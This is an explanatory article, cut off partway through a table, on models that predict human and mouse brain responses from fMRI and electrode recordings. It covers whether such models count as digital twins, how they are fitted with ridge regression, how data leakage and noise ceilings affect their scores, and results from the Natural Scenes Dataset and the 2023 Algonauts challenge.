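# Models that predict human brain responses from fMRI and intracranial recordings: are they digital twins?

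## What is a brain encoding model, and when does it count as a digital twin?

A brain encoding model is a computer program that predicts the brain activity a stimulus will evoke, such as the response to a photograph, a film clip or a stretch of speech. To build one, researchers record a person's brain activity for hours while the person watches or listens, then fit a mathematical function that links the stimuli to the recordings. If the function also predicts responses to stimuli that weren't used to fit it, researchers can run experiments on the model that would otherwise need a volunteer and a scanner. Neuroscientists call these in-silico experiments.

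Some developers of these models now call them digital twins of the human brain. Whether the name fits depends on the model and on whether "digital twin" is used in its strict or loose sense.

### What the recordings measure

Most human encoding models use data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses. Because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, the scanner's signal rises slightly. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is slow. After a brief burst of neural activity, it rises, peaks about five seconds later and then falls, a pattern called the haemodynamic response. The scanner takes an image of the whole brain every one or two seconds (the repetition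 time, or TR) and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, usually two or three millimetres across. Researchers often map voxel values onto points on the surface of the cortex, called vertices, or average them over larger patches, called parcels.

Two events half a second apart therefore blur into a single peak. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their model on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI, and they concede that fMRI misses the millisecond dynamics of neurons no matter how much data is collected. But fMRI can record a healthy volunteer's whole brain without surgery, and the same volunteer can come back week after week.

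Intracranial recording is faster than fMRI but covers less of the brain. Surgeons lay electrodes on the surface of the brain or insert thin ones into its depths, usually because a patient has epilepsy that drugs do not control and doctors need to find where the seizures start. During the hospital stay, researchers can ask the patient to listen to a story or look at pictures. The electrodes measure voltage directly, many hundreds of times a second, so there is no five-second lag as in fMRI. Most studies use high-gamma activity, the power of the fast part of the signal (roughly 70 to 150 Hz), which rises when neurons near the electrode fire more. Doctors choose where to put the electrodes based on medical need, so the layout differs for every patient and most of the brain goes unrecorded. The recordings also come only from people ill enough to need the operation.

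As encoding models normally use them, both methods pool the activity of a great many neurons.

### Encoding and decoding

Suppose a person in a scanner sees a photograph of a face. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. An encoding model uses the photograph to predict how strongly this region will respond. A decoding model does the reverse, using the response to infer that the person saw a face or to try to reconstruct the photograph.

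Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, carried out the encoding half of this example. They first found the face area in each of four participants with a localizer, a short standard experiment that contrasts the responses to different kinds of stimuli. They did the same for regions that prefer bodies and places. Then they showed every participant 185 photographs, each at least 20 times, over about ten hours of scanning. The same photographs went through ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises objects, and from one of its layers the researchers took the list of numbers by which the network represents each picture (an embedding). The predicted response of a region is a weighted sum of those numbers:

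predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values change with each photograph, while the weights w and the constant b stay the same for a given region. The researchers estimated w and b from some of the photographs and tested them on the rest.

A model that they fitted to one participant produced predictions that correlated at 0.83, on average across the regions, with that participant's responses to new photographs. That is very high for brain data, and two other results from the same study show what lies behind it. When the researchers used one participant's model to predict another participant's responses, the correlation was still 0.79. And when they looked within a single category, at faces only or scenes only, a model of the group's average responses managed about 0.56. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since correlations shrink when the range of responses narrows. Still,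 a good part of the model's success comes from telling a face from a non-face, and very little of it depends on whose brain supplied the data. (These are averages over whole regions; finer patterns may differ more between people.)

An encoding model needs brain recordings only while researchers are fitting and checking it, whereas a decoder needs a new recording each time someone uses it. After that, the encoding model runs on stimuli alone, which makes it a candidate for standing in for a person. Researchers can also turn an encoding model into a decoder by predicting the response to each of a thousand candidate pictures and choosing the picture whose predicted response is closest to the measured one. Turning a decoder into an encoding model is harder. For example, a decoder that sorts faces from houses doesn't predict how strongly the face area will respond to a cartoon cat.

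### The strict and the loose sense of "digital twin"

The term "digital twin" comes from aerospace. NASA engineers introduced it around 2010 for a simulation of one particular vehicle that uses the vehicle's sensor readings and history to mirror its life. The US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), extended the idea to natural and social systems. Under their definition, a digital twin mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in new data as the system changes, makes predictions, and informs decisions. The committee considered the two-way interaction between the twin and the system central. With a cancer patient, for example, new scans correct the model, and the model's output then shapes the treatment, which changes the patient. The committee therefore described a twin as "more than just simulation and modeling", though several experts told it that no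 common definition exists.

A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues applies the strict sense to the brain. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, they reserve the term for a model of one specific person's brain that stays connected to that brain through new measurements. They argue that measurement limits such models more than computing power does. Scientists can map every connection between a roundworm's 302 neurons but cannot come near that for a human's roughly 86 billion, so the researchers grade twins by how finely, completely and repeatedly someone can measure the brain being modelled. They treat a loop in which the model and the living brain correct each other as a later goal. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that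 the review classes present systems as partial counterparts. It also mentions a 2025 count of human digital twins across medicine, in which only 18 of 149 studies met criteria for personalisation, updating and prediction.

The loose sense of "digital twin" requires much less. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented a model of fMRI responses to video, sound and language that "acts as a digital twin of human neural activity". The phrase doesn't refer to any particular person. Meta says the model's appeal is that researchers can test theories without recruiting people. The technical paper on the same model, by d'Ascoli and colleagues, uses the better term "digital model". *Neural Digital Twins* (2026) defines four levels: digital representation, digital model, digital shadow and digital twin. Engineers usually distinguish the last three by the flow of data. A model has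 no ongoing data exchange with its original, a shadow keeps receiving data from it, and a twin also acts back on it. By this definition, an encoding model that researchers fit once and then freeze is a digital model, however accurate it is. This isn't necessarily a drawback, because for many scientific questions a good model of people in general is more useful than a faithful copy of one person.

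The term "brain twin" can also mean a quite different kind of model, which *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) describes as a biophysical simulation calibrated to one person's scans. In a study of 6,986 people, which The Brighter Side of News covers in *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, researchers simulated 90 connected brain regions for each participant and adjusted the simulation until its signal resembled that person's resting fMRI. In a comparison covering 2,018 of the participants, the personal versions matched the recordings 12% better on average than group versions. Such a twin is individual, but it was tuned to a resting brain and takes no picture or sentence as input, so it cannot predict the brain's response to one as an encoding model does.

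### Four tests

The two strict definitions imply four tests for encoding models, though neither definition sets a passing score. Together, the tests require much more than a high correlation between predicted and measured brain responses.

A twin has to be accurate on new stimuli. The National Academies' committee added predictive capability to an older definition because a twin must predict more than the data already collected. How much accuracy on new stimuli proves depends on how different they are from the training data. An out-of-distribution test, which uses a kind of stimulus absent from the training data, is much harder than a test on another episode of a series used in training. The model can predict the response to that episode fairly easily by using the regularities of the series.

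A digital twin also has to be faithful to one individual. A model of Anna's brain should predict Anna's responses better than it predicts Ben's, and better than a model of the average person predicts Anna's. The face-area study shows that accuracy alone does not establish this, because one person's model worked nearly as well for another person. Staying faithful to an individual also requires updating, because brains change with learning, age and illness, and a model that matches Anna now may match her less well in a few years. A separate test for updating would do little to distinguish today's models, since they are largely static.

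To inform decisions, a twin must correctly predict what would happen if somebody changed something. Changing the stimulus is the easier case. Researchers can run a localizer on the model, comparing its responses to faces and places, and check the result against a real one; d'Ascoli and colleagues did so and recovered the fusiform face area. Even then, a model can be right for the wrong reason. In films, faces appear together with bodies and voices, so a model may attribute to the face a response that the voice caused, and the error stays hidden until someone presents the two separately. An ordinary encoding model cannot predict the effects of changing the brain itself with a drug, a current or a lesion, because it has inputs for pictures and sounds but none for these interventions.

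The last test is whether the model predicts behaviour. A brain moves a body and makes choices as well as responding to sights and sounds. A model might predict exactly how a smoker's visual cortex responds to a picture of a cigarette without predicting whether the smoker will light one. d'Ascoli and colleagues say their model treats the brain as a "passive observer", which they consider a more fundamental limitation than its coarse resolution. This test matters most to anyone who hopes to learn about human values or decisions from encoding models.

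### The mouse visual cortex as the standard

The model that comes closest to passing is of a mouse. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows when the cell is active, and filmed the cells with a microscope through a window in the skull. Human studies of the kind covered here cannot use this method. The mice stood on a treadmill with their heads fixed and watched video, including clips from action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice see little detail but respond strongly to movement, as Stanford explains in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*. The team trained the shared part of the model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons.

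The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looks from where the mouse's eye is pointing. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the animal is. The largest part, the core, turns the video into features. The readout then predicts each neuron's response separately, as a weighted sum of those features at one spot in the visual field. For a new mouse, the researchers froze the core and fitted only the other three parts. The design assumes that mice share most of their visual processing and that a short recording is enough to capture how each one differs.

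The assumption held up well. Wang and colleagues scored each neuron by the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, divided by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given how noisy the neuron is. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching video to reach a median score above 0.65. Models without the core, trained entirely on a single mouse, needed more than an hour. The advantage carried over to artificial patterns that were not used to train any part of the model. For drifting striped patches, 16 minutes of ordinary video were enough to reach a median above 0.55.

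Their most instructive check runs a classic experiment in both the animal and the model. Many neurons in visual cortex prefer edges at a particular angle. The researchers measured this preference in about 30,000 neurons from three new mice, then showed the model the same patterns. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preferences, the preferred angles in the mice and the model differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cut-off that included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. The agreement is impressive, but it covers only neurons with a clear preference, and more than half of those measured did not meet even the looser cut-off.

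The mouse model predicts responses to new stimuli very well, and it is specific to an individual animal down to single cells, which no fMRI model can be. Although the model received no anatomical data, the researchers could use its fitted weights to assign neurons to 11 cell types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. It falls short on the other tests. Wang and colleagues checked only interventions that change what the mouse sees, not ones that change its brain. The model takes running and pupil size as inputs but does not predict behaviour, and the researchers restrict their claim to parts of the visual system under passive viewing. It is also not a twin in the strict sense, because part of one animal's visual cortex was used for electron microscopy and that animal's model can take in no further measurements from it. Stanford counts it as an advantage that such a twin outlasts its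 mouse. Wang and colleagues agree, noting that experiments on the model can continue after the tissue is gone. They call this model a digital twin of the dataset from that animal, but claim only progress towards a digital twin of the mouse visual system as a whole.

No current human recording captures tens of thousands of single neurons, so human models cannot match these results cell for cell. Researchers can still test them the same way, by using new kinds of stimuli, modeling a specific individual, and running the same experiment on the brain and the model. Andreas Tolias, the senior author, told Stanford he expects there will eventually be digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain".

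Tolias also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that connects this work with AI safety. The paper observes that people cope well in conditions far from anything they have experienced, and it looks for ways to make AI systems respond as safely to unexpected inputs. One proposal is to build "sensory digital twins", find out what makes them robust, and use the same mechanism in AI. The paper calls many such proposals embryonic and warns that copying the human brain wholesale would copy its vices as well as its strengths. A twin in the loose sense would be enough for the sensory proposal, because the model has to hold up on unfamiliar stimuli but does not have to match a particular individual's visual system. The more ambitious ideas, such as inferring the brain's own reward functions or simulating a brain together with its body, would need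 models that also cover behaviour.

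## How is an encoding model fitted and scored?

Most labs follow much the same steps to build an encoding model. They show a volunteer many stimuli in the scanner, clean up the scans, and convert the stimuli into embeddings with a pretrained AI model. They then align the embeddings with the slow BOLD signal, fit a regression for each voxel, and compare its predictions with held-out recordings. Labs make such different choices within these steps that their results are hard to compare, so Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) packaged the steps in an open-source library, *LITcoder*. Many of the choices matter little, but the way researchers split the data into training and test sets can make a model with no information about the stimulus's content score as well as a large language model.

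### Stimuli, scans and embeddings

In one story dataset that Binhuraib and colleagues use, eight people each listened to 26 autobiographical stories, about 320 minutes in all, plus a ten-minute story that the experimenters played in every session. The 26 stories are used to fit the model, and the repeated one is used to test it. Averaging several responses to the same story cancels some of the noise, and the differences between them show how much noise there was. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) notes that most experiments of this kind test on repeated material for this reason.

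Preprocessing software then corrects the scans for head movement and, if the researchers want to compare people, warps each brain onto a standard template. Researchers usually also rescale each voxel's signal to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Scans taken while people view photographs need an extra step. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of scans from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs, a new picture appeared every four seconds, well before the response to the previous one had faded, so the researchers had to separate the overlapping responses to get one number per voxel for each showing.

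The embeddings come from the inner layers of a trained network, as in the face-area study. For speech, a language model produces an embedding for each word or piece of a word, about three or four a second, while the scanner takes an image only every 1.5 to 2 seconds. Binhuraib and colleagues compared several ways of combining the embeddings that fall within one scan. Averaging and summing did about equally well, and keeping only the last one did consistently worse.

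This choice can also affect which AI model looks most like the brain. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, compared language models that use only the preceding words, as GPT does, with models that use the words on both sides. On one dataset, the GPT-type model predicted brain responses significantly better in 51.1% of the pairings when they kept only the last embedding, but in less than 10% when they averaged or summed the embeddings.

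### Allowing for the haemodynamic delay

The BOLD signal lags behind neural activity, so each scan mostly reflects what the person heard several seconds earlier. The simplest correction is to assume a fixed delay. For a dataset of spoken stories, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) followed earlier work and paired each scan with the word closest to four seconds before it. This method treats the delay as the same everywhere in the brain, and it links each scan to a single word even though the signal reflects many.

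A finite impulse response model avoids both assumptions. Researchers make several copies of the embeddings, delay each copy by a different amount, and let the regression work out how much weight each delay deserves. With delays of two, four, six and eight seconds, the prediction at time t is:

predicted response(t) = w₂·x(t − 2) + w₄·x(t − 4) + w₆·x(t − 6) + w₈·x(t − 8)

Here x(t − 4) is the embedding of whatever was playing four seconds before t, and w₄ is the list of weights for that delay. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A voxel with a fast blood response gets larger weights at the short delays. Including several delays makes the regression bigger. *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer* (2023) uses these four delays, so an embedding of 768 numbers becomes 3,072.

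Labs differ on how long the delays should be. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses three delays, the longest 6.4 seconds, whereas *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) cites studies that cover the whole haemodynamic response, about 20 seconds. In two of the three datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues tested, adding delays improved predictions up to about 9 to 12 seconds. Longer delays helped little or made predictions worse, probably because the extra weights had begun to fit noise.

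A model can also learn the delay as a filter that slides along the stimulus. Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs*, tried filters of different lengths on held-out episodes of the sitcom *Friends*. The correlation was 0.200 with no alignment, 0.282 with a filter of about 13 seconds, and 0.304 with one of 67 seconds. No haemodynamic response lasts 67 seconds, so the final improvement must have another source. The researchers suggest that a long stretch of context helps to predict the response, so a long filter can capture context as well as correct for the delay.

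When the stimuli are separate photographs, researchers can account for the delay before fitting the regression. The Natural Scenes Dataset team made a library of 20 possible response curves and assigned each voxel the one that fitted it best.

### Ridge regression

The researchers now have a table of embeddings and, for each voxel, a column of measured responses. They need weights that turn one into the other. The standard method is ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

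w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

- X is the table of embeddings, with one row for each scan or photograph and one column for each feature, including any delayed copies.
- y is the list of one voxel's responses, in the same order as the rows of X.
- w is the list of weights the researchers want, one for each feature.
- λ (lambda) is a number, zero or larger, that sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.
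- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The raised T means swapping rows and columns, and the raised −1 means taking the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing.

The formula gives the weights w that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors on the training data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Setting the derivative of this total with respect to w to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of XᵀX + λI gives the solution. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary least squares.

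The penalty is essential when features outnumber samples, which is common in this field. GPT-2 XL, a language model used in many brain studies, has embeddings of 1,600 numbers. One popular dataset has only 384 sentences in its larger experiment. With so few rows, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, including its noise.

For example, suppose there is one training sample with two features, both equal to 1, and the voxel's response is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this sample perfectly, including 1 and 1 or 100 and −98. For a new stimulus with features 1 and 0, the first pair predicts a response of 1 and the second predicts 100. Ridge regression gives both weights the value 2/(2 + λ), which is just under 1 when λ is small. The fit to the training sample is no longer perfect, but the prediction for the new stimulus is sensible.

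With real data, the penalty shrinks some combinations of features much more than others. It shrinks a combination most when the training stimuli hardly vary along it, because its estimated effect is then mostly noise. Where the stimuli vary a lot, the data provide plenty of evidence about the effect and the penalty changes the estimate very little. Ridge multiplies each component of the least-squares solution by d²/(d² + λ), where d measures how much the stimuli vary in that direction. This is useful even with many samples. *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) used ridge with 69,202 scans and 16,384 features, since many features of a neural network rise and fall together and are hard to separate with ordinary least squares.

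Each voxel gets its own weights, but for a given λ the matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ is the same for every voxel. A computer can calculate it once and then multiply it by each voxel's y, so fitting a hundred thousand voxels is practical.

Ordinary ridge regression uses a single penalty for all features. Feghhi and colleagues point out that this can bias it against a few simple features, such as the number of words in a sentence, when researchers combine them with a large embedding. They therefore use banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own λ. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* does the same with its social, descriptive and visual features. Otherwise, the form of the penalty seems to matter little. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* cites earlier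 evidence that different penalties give similar results on fMRI, as long as researchers choose the penalty's strength separately for each voxel.

### Choosing λ

Researchers choose λ by holding back part of the training data for validation, trying a range of values and keeping the one that predicts the held-back part best. They cannot choose the value that best fits the data used for training, because that is always λ = 0. If they chose λ by its score on the test data, that score would overstate how well the model predicts new data. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tries 15 values between 1 and 10 billion for each voxel. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) repeats the validation procedure 50 times, holding back a different random 20% of the training data each time, and then scores the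 model on a separate story.

When there is too little data for a separate test set, researchers use nested cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five blocks and hold one out for testing. They use the other four to choose λ by validation and refit the model with that λ, then score it on the held-out block. They repeat this with each of the other blocks held out and combine the scores.

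Every other choice, such as which layer of the network supplies the embeddings, should be made with the same care, but often isn't. Even Hadidi and colleagues, who criticize careless methods, report the layer that does best on the test data. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues noticed another small leak in the Algonauts competition, in which teams predict brain responses to unfamiliar films. The website returned a separate score for each film, so a team could submit several models and then pick the best one for each. This would have raised Torrico Villanueva and colleagues' own score from 0.2085 to 0.2105. The rules allowed it, but the researchers admit that it partly defeated the aim of finding one model that works on everything.

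### How leakage inflates scores

Leakage happens when information about the test data gets into the fitting. In fMRI, this is mainly because scans taken close together in time are similar. The BOLD signal changes slowly, so two scans a couple of seconds apart look alike whatever is on the screen, and slow drifts make even more distant scans resemble each other. If researchers shuffle the scans of a film and put a random tenth in the test set, nearly every test scan will have close neighbours in the training set. A model can then do well by predicting responses similar to those neighbours. To prevent this, researchers hold out a contiguous block, such as a whole scene, or better still an entire film.

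Hadidi and colleagues measured how much shuffling distorts the scores. They re-analysed three datasets from a widely cited 2021 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models. In the first, ten people read short passages in a scanner; in the second, five people listened to stories in a scanner; in the third, five patients with implanted electrodes read sentences. They also built a model that contains no linguistic information. Its embedding for each moment is similar to those of nearby moments in the same passage and unrelated to those of any other passage. With shuffled data, GPT-2 XL did not significantly beat this model on any of the three datasets. With contiguous blocks, the model's score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT-2 XL also scored lower than before, but clearly above zero.

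Shuffling inflates some models' scores more than others, so it also makes the rankings unreliable. In the passage-reading data, the layers of GPT-2 XL that did best with shuffled data tended to do worst with contiguous blocks, with correlations between the two sets of scores from −0.60 to −0.86. In one of the best-known findings of the 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the better a language model predicts the next word, the better it predicts the brain. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. With contiguous blocks, however, Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable relationship among the language models on these datasets. A significant correlation appeared only when they added much simpler models that give each word the same embedding in every context.

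This is not a reason to dismiss the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 language studies on other datasets, and only one had shuffled its data. A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Open reviews* (2025), called the criticism correct but worried that readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater". The reviewer pointed out that larger studies with longer stories do find the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction. Hadidi and colleagues now limit their conclusion to the three datasets. They also found that shuffling does less harm to the electrode recordings than to fMRI.

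Contiguous blocks don't prevent all leakage between training and test data. The last training scan and the first test scan are still neighbours at the edge of a block, so Binhuraib and colleagues also offer an option to trim the edges, which lowered scores a little further in their tests. The delayed copies of the embeddings can also cross the boundary, so *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* applies its delays within each film separately. *Open reviews* identifies rescaling as another source of leakage. If researchers compute a mean and standard deviation from all the data before splitting them, the training set contains information about the test set.

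Training one model on several people creates another way for information about the test data to leak into training. Different people's brains respond to the same film in partly similar ways, so fitting a model to Anna's response to an episode helps it predict Ben's, even if Ben's response was held out. To prevent this, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) held out the same videos for every participant in *TRIBE*, the forerunner of Meta's later model.

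### The noise ceiling

The usual score for a voxel is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the test data. Correlation depends on whether the two rise and fall together but not on their size, so predictions that are all half as large as they should be can still score a perfect 1. Feghhi and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average training response. A model scores below zero on this measure if its squared errors are larger in total.

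Neither measure accounts for noise, so researchers also estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. When someone looks at the same photograph three times, the scanner records three different responses. A model that receives only the photograph makes the same prediction each time, so even a perfect model cannot match all three.

For the Natural Scenes Dataset, the researchers treated each response as the sum of a signal, which depends only on the picture, and random noise. They estimated the noise from how much a voxel's responses to the same picture varied, and attributed the remaining variation to the signal. Dividing the standard deviation of the signal by that of the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio, s. Averaging n showings of each picture leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the noise by n. The share of the variance in the averaged responses that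 a model could explain is therefore:

NC = s² / (s² + 1/n)

If signal and noise are equally strong in a voxel, then s = 1, and the ceiling with three showings of each picture is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. With one showing it would be 50%, and with ten about 91%. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the responses averaged over three showings, the model explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. Since only 75% was explainable, the model has captured 0.36/0.75, or 48%, of the explainable variance.

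The ceiling depends on what counts as noise. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, volunteers pressed a button to report whether they had seen each picture before. The brain may respond differently to a picture it recognises on the third showing than it did on the first, and the formula counts that difference as noise even though it is real brain activity. The ceiling therefore applies only to models that take the picture as their sole input. A model that also received the viewing history could in principle exceed it on individual showings.

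### Why raw and normalised scores don't compare

Papers report the result in the example above in at least four ways, all of them correct:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | r | 0.60 |
| Variance explained | r² | 36% |
| Normalised correlation | r / √NC | 0.69 |
| Share of explainable variance | r² / NC | 48% |

The same model could score 0.60 in one paper and 0.69 in another if the papers scored it in different ways, so the higher number doesn't necessarily indicate a better model. Specialists also confuse these measures. d'Ascoli and colleagues divided their model's correlation by the highest correlation possible for films that their participants had watched twice. This gave 0.54 on average, which they described as 54% of the explainable variance. The share of explainable variance is actually the square of this normalised correlation, about 29%. The same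 model's raw correlations were 0.32 on new episodes of *Friends* and 0.21 on unfamiliar films.

Even on one scale, raw scores would not be directly comparable, because they depend on the recordings as well as the model. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a typical voxel in visual cortex has a ceiling of 36% of the variance with three showings, so a correlation of 0.6 would be a perfect score there. In the example voxel, the same correlation meant that the model explained less than half of the variance it could have explained. The face-area study's 0.83 was for whole regions, with at least 20 showings of each picture. With 20 showings, even a voxel with s = 1 has a ceiling of 95%. Comparing that 0.83 with the 0.32 for *Friends* would mostly compare the noise in the two sets of recordings.

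Researchers also differ in which voxels they include in the score. d'Ascoli and colleagues average over the whole cortex, including areas that barely respond to films, while *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* also looks separately at the 10,000 voxels that its models predict best. An average over only the best-predicted voxels will be higher.

Normalised scores are unreliable when the ceiling is very low, because a small error in estimating the ceiling changes the result a great deal. Researchers must also calculate the ceiling in the same way as the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does not normalise its scores because they are means over recording sites, while the published ceilings for its datasets are medians. Normalising also does not correct for leakage. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL explained 100% of the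 explainable variance in one dataset, but they used shuffled splits that later turned out to favour an empty model. The safest comparison is between models that the same researchers have scored on the same recordings, with the same split and the same voxels.

### What a high score licenses

If a model scores well on properly separated test data, the embedding contains information that is linearly related to the brain's response. This requires more than the information being present. A photograph's pixels contain all of its visual information, but a weighted sum of their values won't show whether there is a face in it. A network trained to recognise objects rearranges the information so that a weighted sum can pick it out. If the network's embedding predicts responses in the brain's face area, it contains the relevant information in this more accessible form.

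A good prediction score doesn't show which information in the language model produced it. Hadidi and colleagues predicted the same brain responses from very simple features: the position of a word or sentence in the text, the number of words (word rate) and, for the passage-reading data, a fixed embedding for each word. Even when the test data were held out in contiguous blocks, these features accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in each of the three datasets. In the passage-reading data, adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels. Position and word rate also accounted for essentially all of the success of an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights. That model had predicted brain responses surprisingly well, which had led some researchers to conclude that the design of such networks is inherently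 brain-like.

Researchers therefore usually learn more by measuring how much the embedding adds to the simple features. They fit one model with the simple features and another with the simple features plus the embedding, then compare the variance explained. If the simple features explain 10% and the combination 12%, the embedding explains 2% that the simple features don't, however high it scores on its own. This method controls only for the rival explanations that researchers include. It can also understate the embedding's contribution. In some of these texts, meaning builds up steadily from word to word, and Hadidi and colleagues accept that a response predicted by word position may really be a response to meaning.

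Even a large contribution would not show that the brain computes in the same way as the network. Ridge regression can freely reweight thousands of features, so two networks that work quite differently inside can give nearly the same predictions. *Only Brains Align with Brains* finds that diverse vision models do look equivalent under standard scoring. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation: When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One* tests for this problem using human judgements of images instead of brain scans. It generates artificial judgements from each of twenty vision models, fits all twenty to the artificial data, and checks whether the model that produced the data fits best. It finds that the best-fitting model can be a different one. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applies stricter controls to language models and reports that none of the representations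 tested passed and that the controls explained the apparent successes.

A low score is also ambiguous. The embedding may lack the information, or it may contain it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. d'Ascoli and colleagues think the linear assumption is probably wrong, so they replace the regression with a neural network that can combine features nonlinearly. This can raise the score, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a flexible enough network could compute much of what the embedding was supposed to provide. Researchers who mainly want accurate predictions can accept this, but those who want to know what a particular embedding has in common with the brain have good reason to keep using ridge regression.

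## How well can models predict the brain's response to a photograph?

In a 2023 competition, the best model captured about 71% of the explainable variance in the parts of the cortex that respond to pictures, partly by using information that wasn't in the picture. The competition and many later models used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so much of the evidence comes from the same eight people.

### Eight people and 70,000 photographs

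The Natural Scenes Dataset contains whole-brain recordings from eight volunteers, in voxels 1.8 millimetres across. They were made with a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnetic field than the 3-tesla machines common in research. Over about a year, each volunteer attended 30 to 40 sessions and saw 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes, most of them three times, for a total of 22,000 to 30,000 trials. A thousand of the photographs were meant to be shown to all eight volunteers, and each of the rest was shown to only one.

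On each trial, the volunteers saw a picture for three seconds and then a blank screen for one, while keeping their eyes on a central dot. They reported whether they had seen the picture at any earlier point in the experiment, which could be months before. This task kept them attentive, and they responded on an average of more than 99% of trials. It also meant that they were remembering, deciding and moving a finger as well as seeing.

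The team used its roughly 280 sessions to scan a few people many times, rather than 280 people once each, because neural networks that process natural scenes need tens or hundreds of thousands of images for training, and a single session fits only 750 trials. Fine patterns of activity also turned out to be stable across sessions in the same person but different between people, so pooling brief scans of many volunteers would have blurred them. The team showed each picture only three times, which is few for fMRI, to make time for more pictures. The stronger scanner partly made up for the noise.

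The eight volunteers are not typical. The team screened 14 people and invited the eight with the best data, based on how still they kept their heads, how strongly their brains responded and how well they did the tasks. It later concluded that data quality would have been substantially worse without this selection. A model's score on the dataset therefore reflects what is possible with unusually good recordings and cooperative volunteers.

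### The 2023 Algonauts challenge

Gifford, Lahner and colleagues (2023), in *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge*, used the dataset for a public competition. For each volunteer, they gave teams between 8,779 and 9,841 pictures with the brain responses, and asked them to predict the responses to another 159 to 395 pictures. The test responses came from each volunteer's last three sessions, which the dataset team had not released. Teams could use any model and any other training data.

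The organisers scored each entry by the percentage of explainable variance it accounted for, averaged over every vertex in the visually responsive cortex of all eight people.

The organizers' baseline, a linear model that used features from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, scored 40.48. The winning team scored 70.8, well ahead of the second-placed team at 63.5. The teams behind the winner were close together, with fifth place at 60.7 and sixth at 60.21. *Aligned with LLM* (2024), which describes the sixth-placed model, reports that it worked best in early visual areas such as V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

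### The winner also used earlier pictures

The winning entry, called the Memory Encoding Model, starts from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The team adjusted this network only slightly, because retraining all of it made the predictions worse than leaving it alone. The model then uses each voxel's position in the brain to select the part of the picture and the network layers used to predict that voxel's response. This suits early visual cortex, where neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. When the team removed the part of the model that selects a location in the picture, the average correlation in primary visual cortex fell from 0.300 to 0.243.

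The main difference from an ordinary encoding model was the input. Besides the current picture, the model received the previous 32 frames, which covered about two minutes. It also received a record of when the current picture had last appeared, the volunteer's button presses and reaction times, and the time since the session began. The team then removed these inputs one at a time from a single version of the model:

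| Input to the model | Competition score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 66.80 |
| Everything except the earlier pictures | 62.65 |
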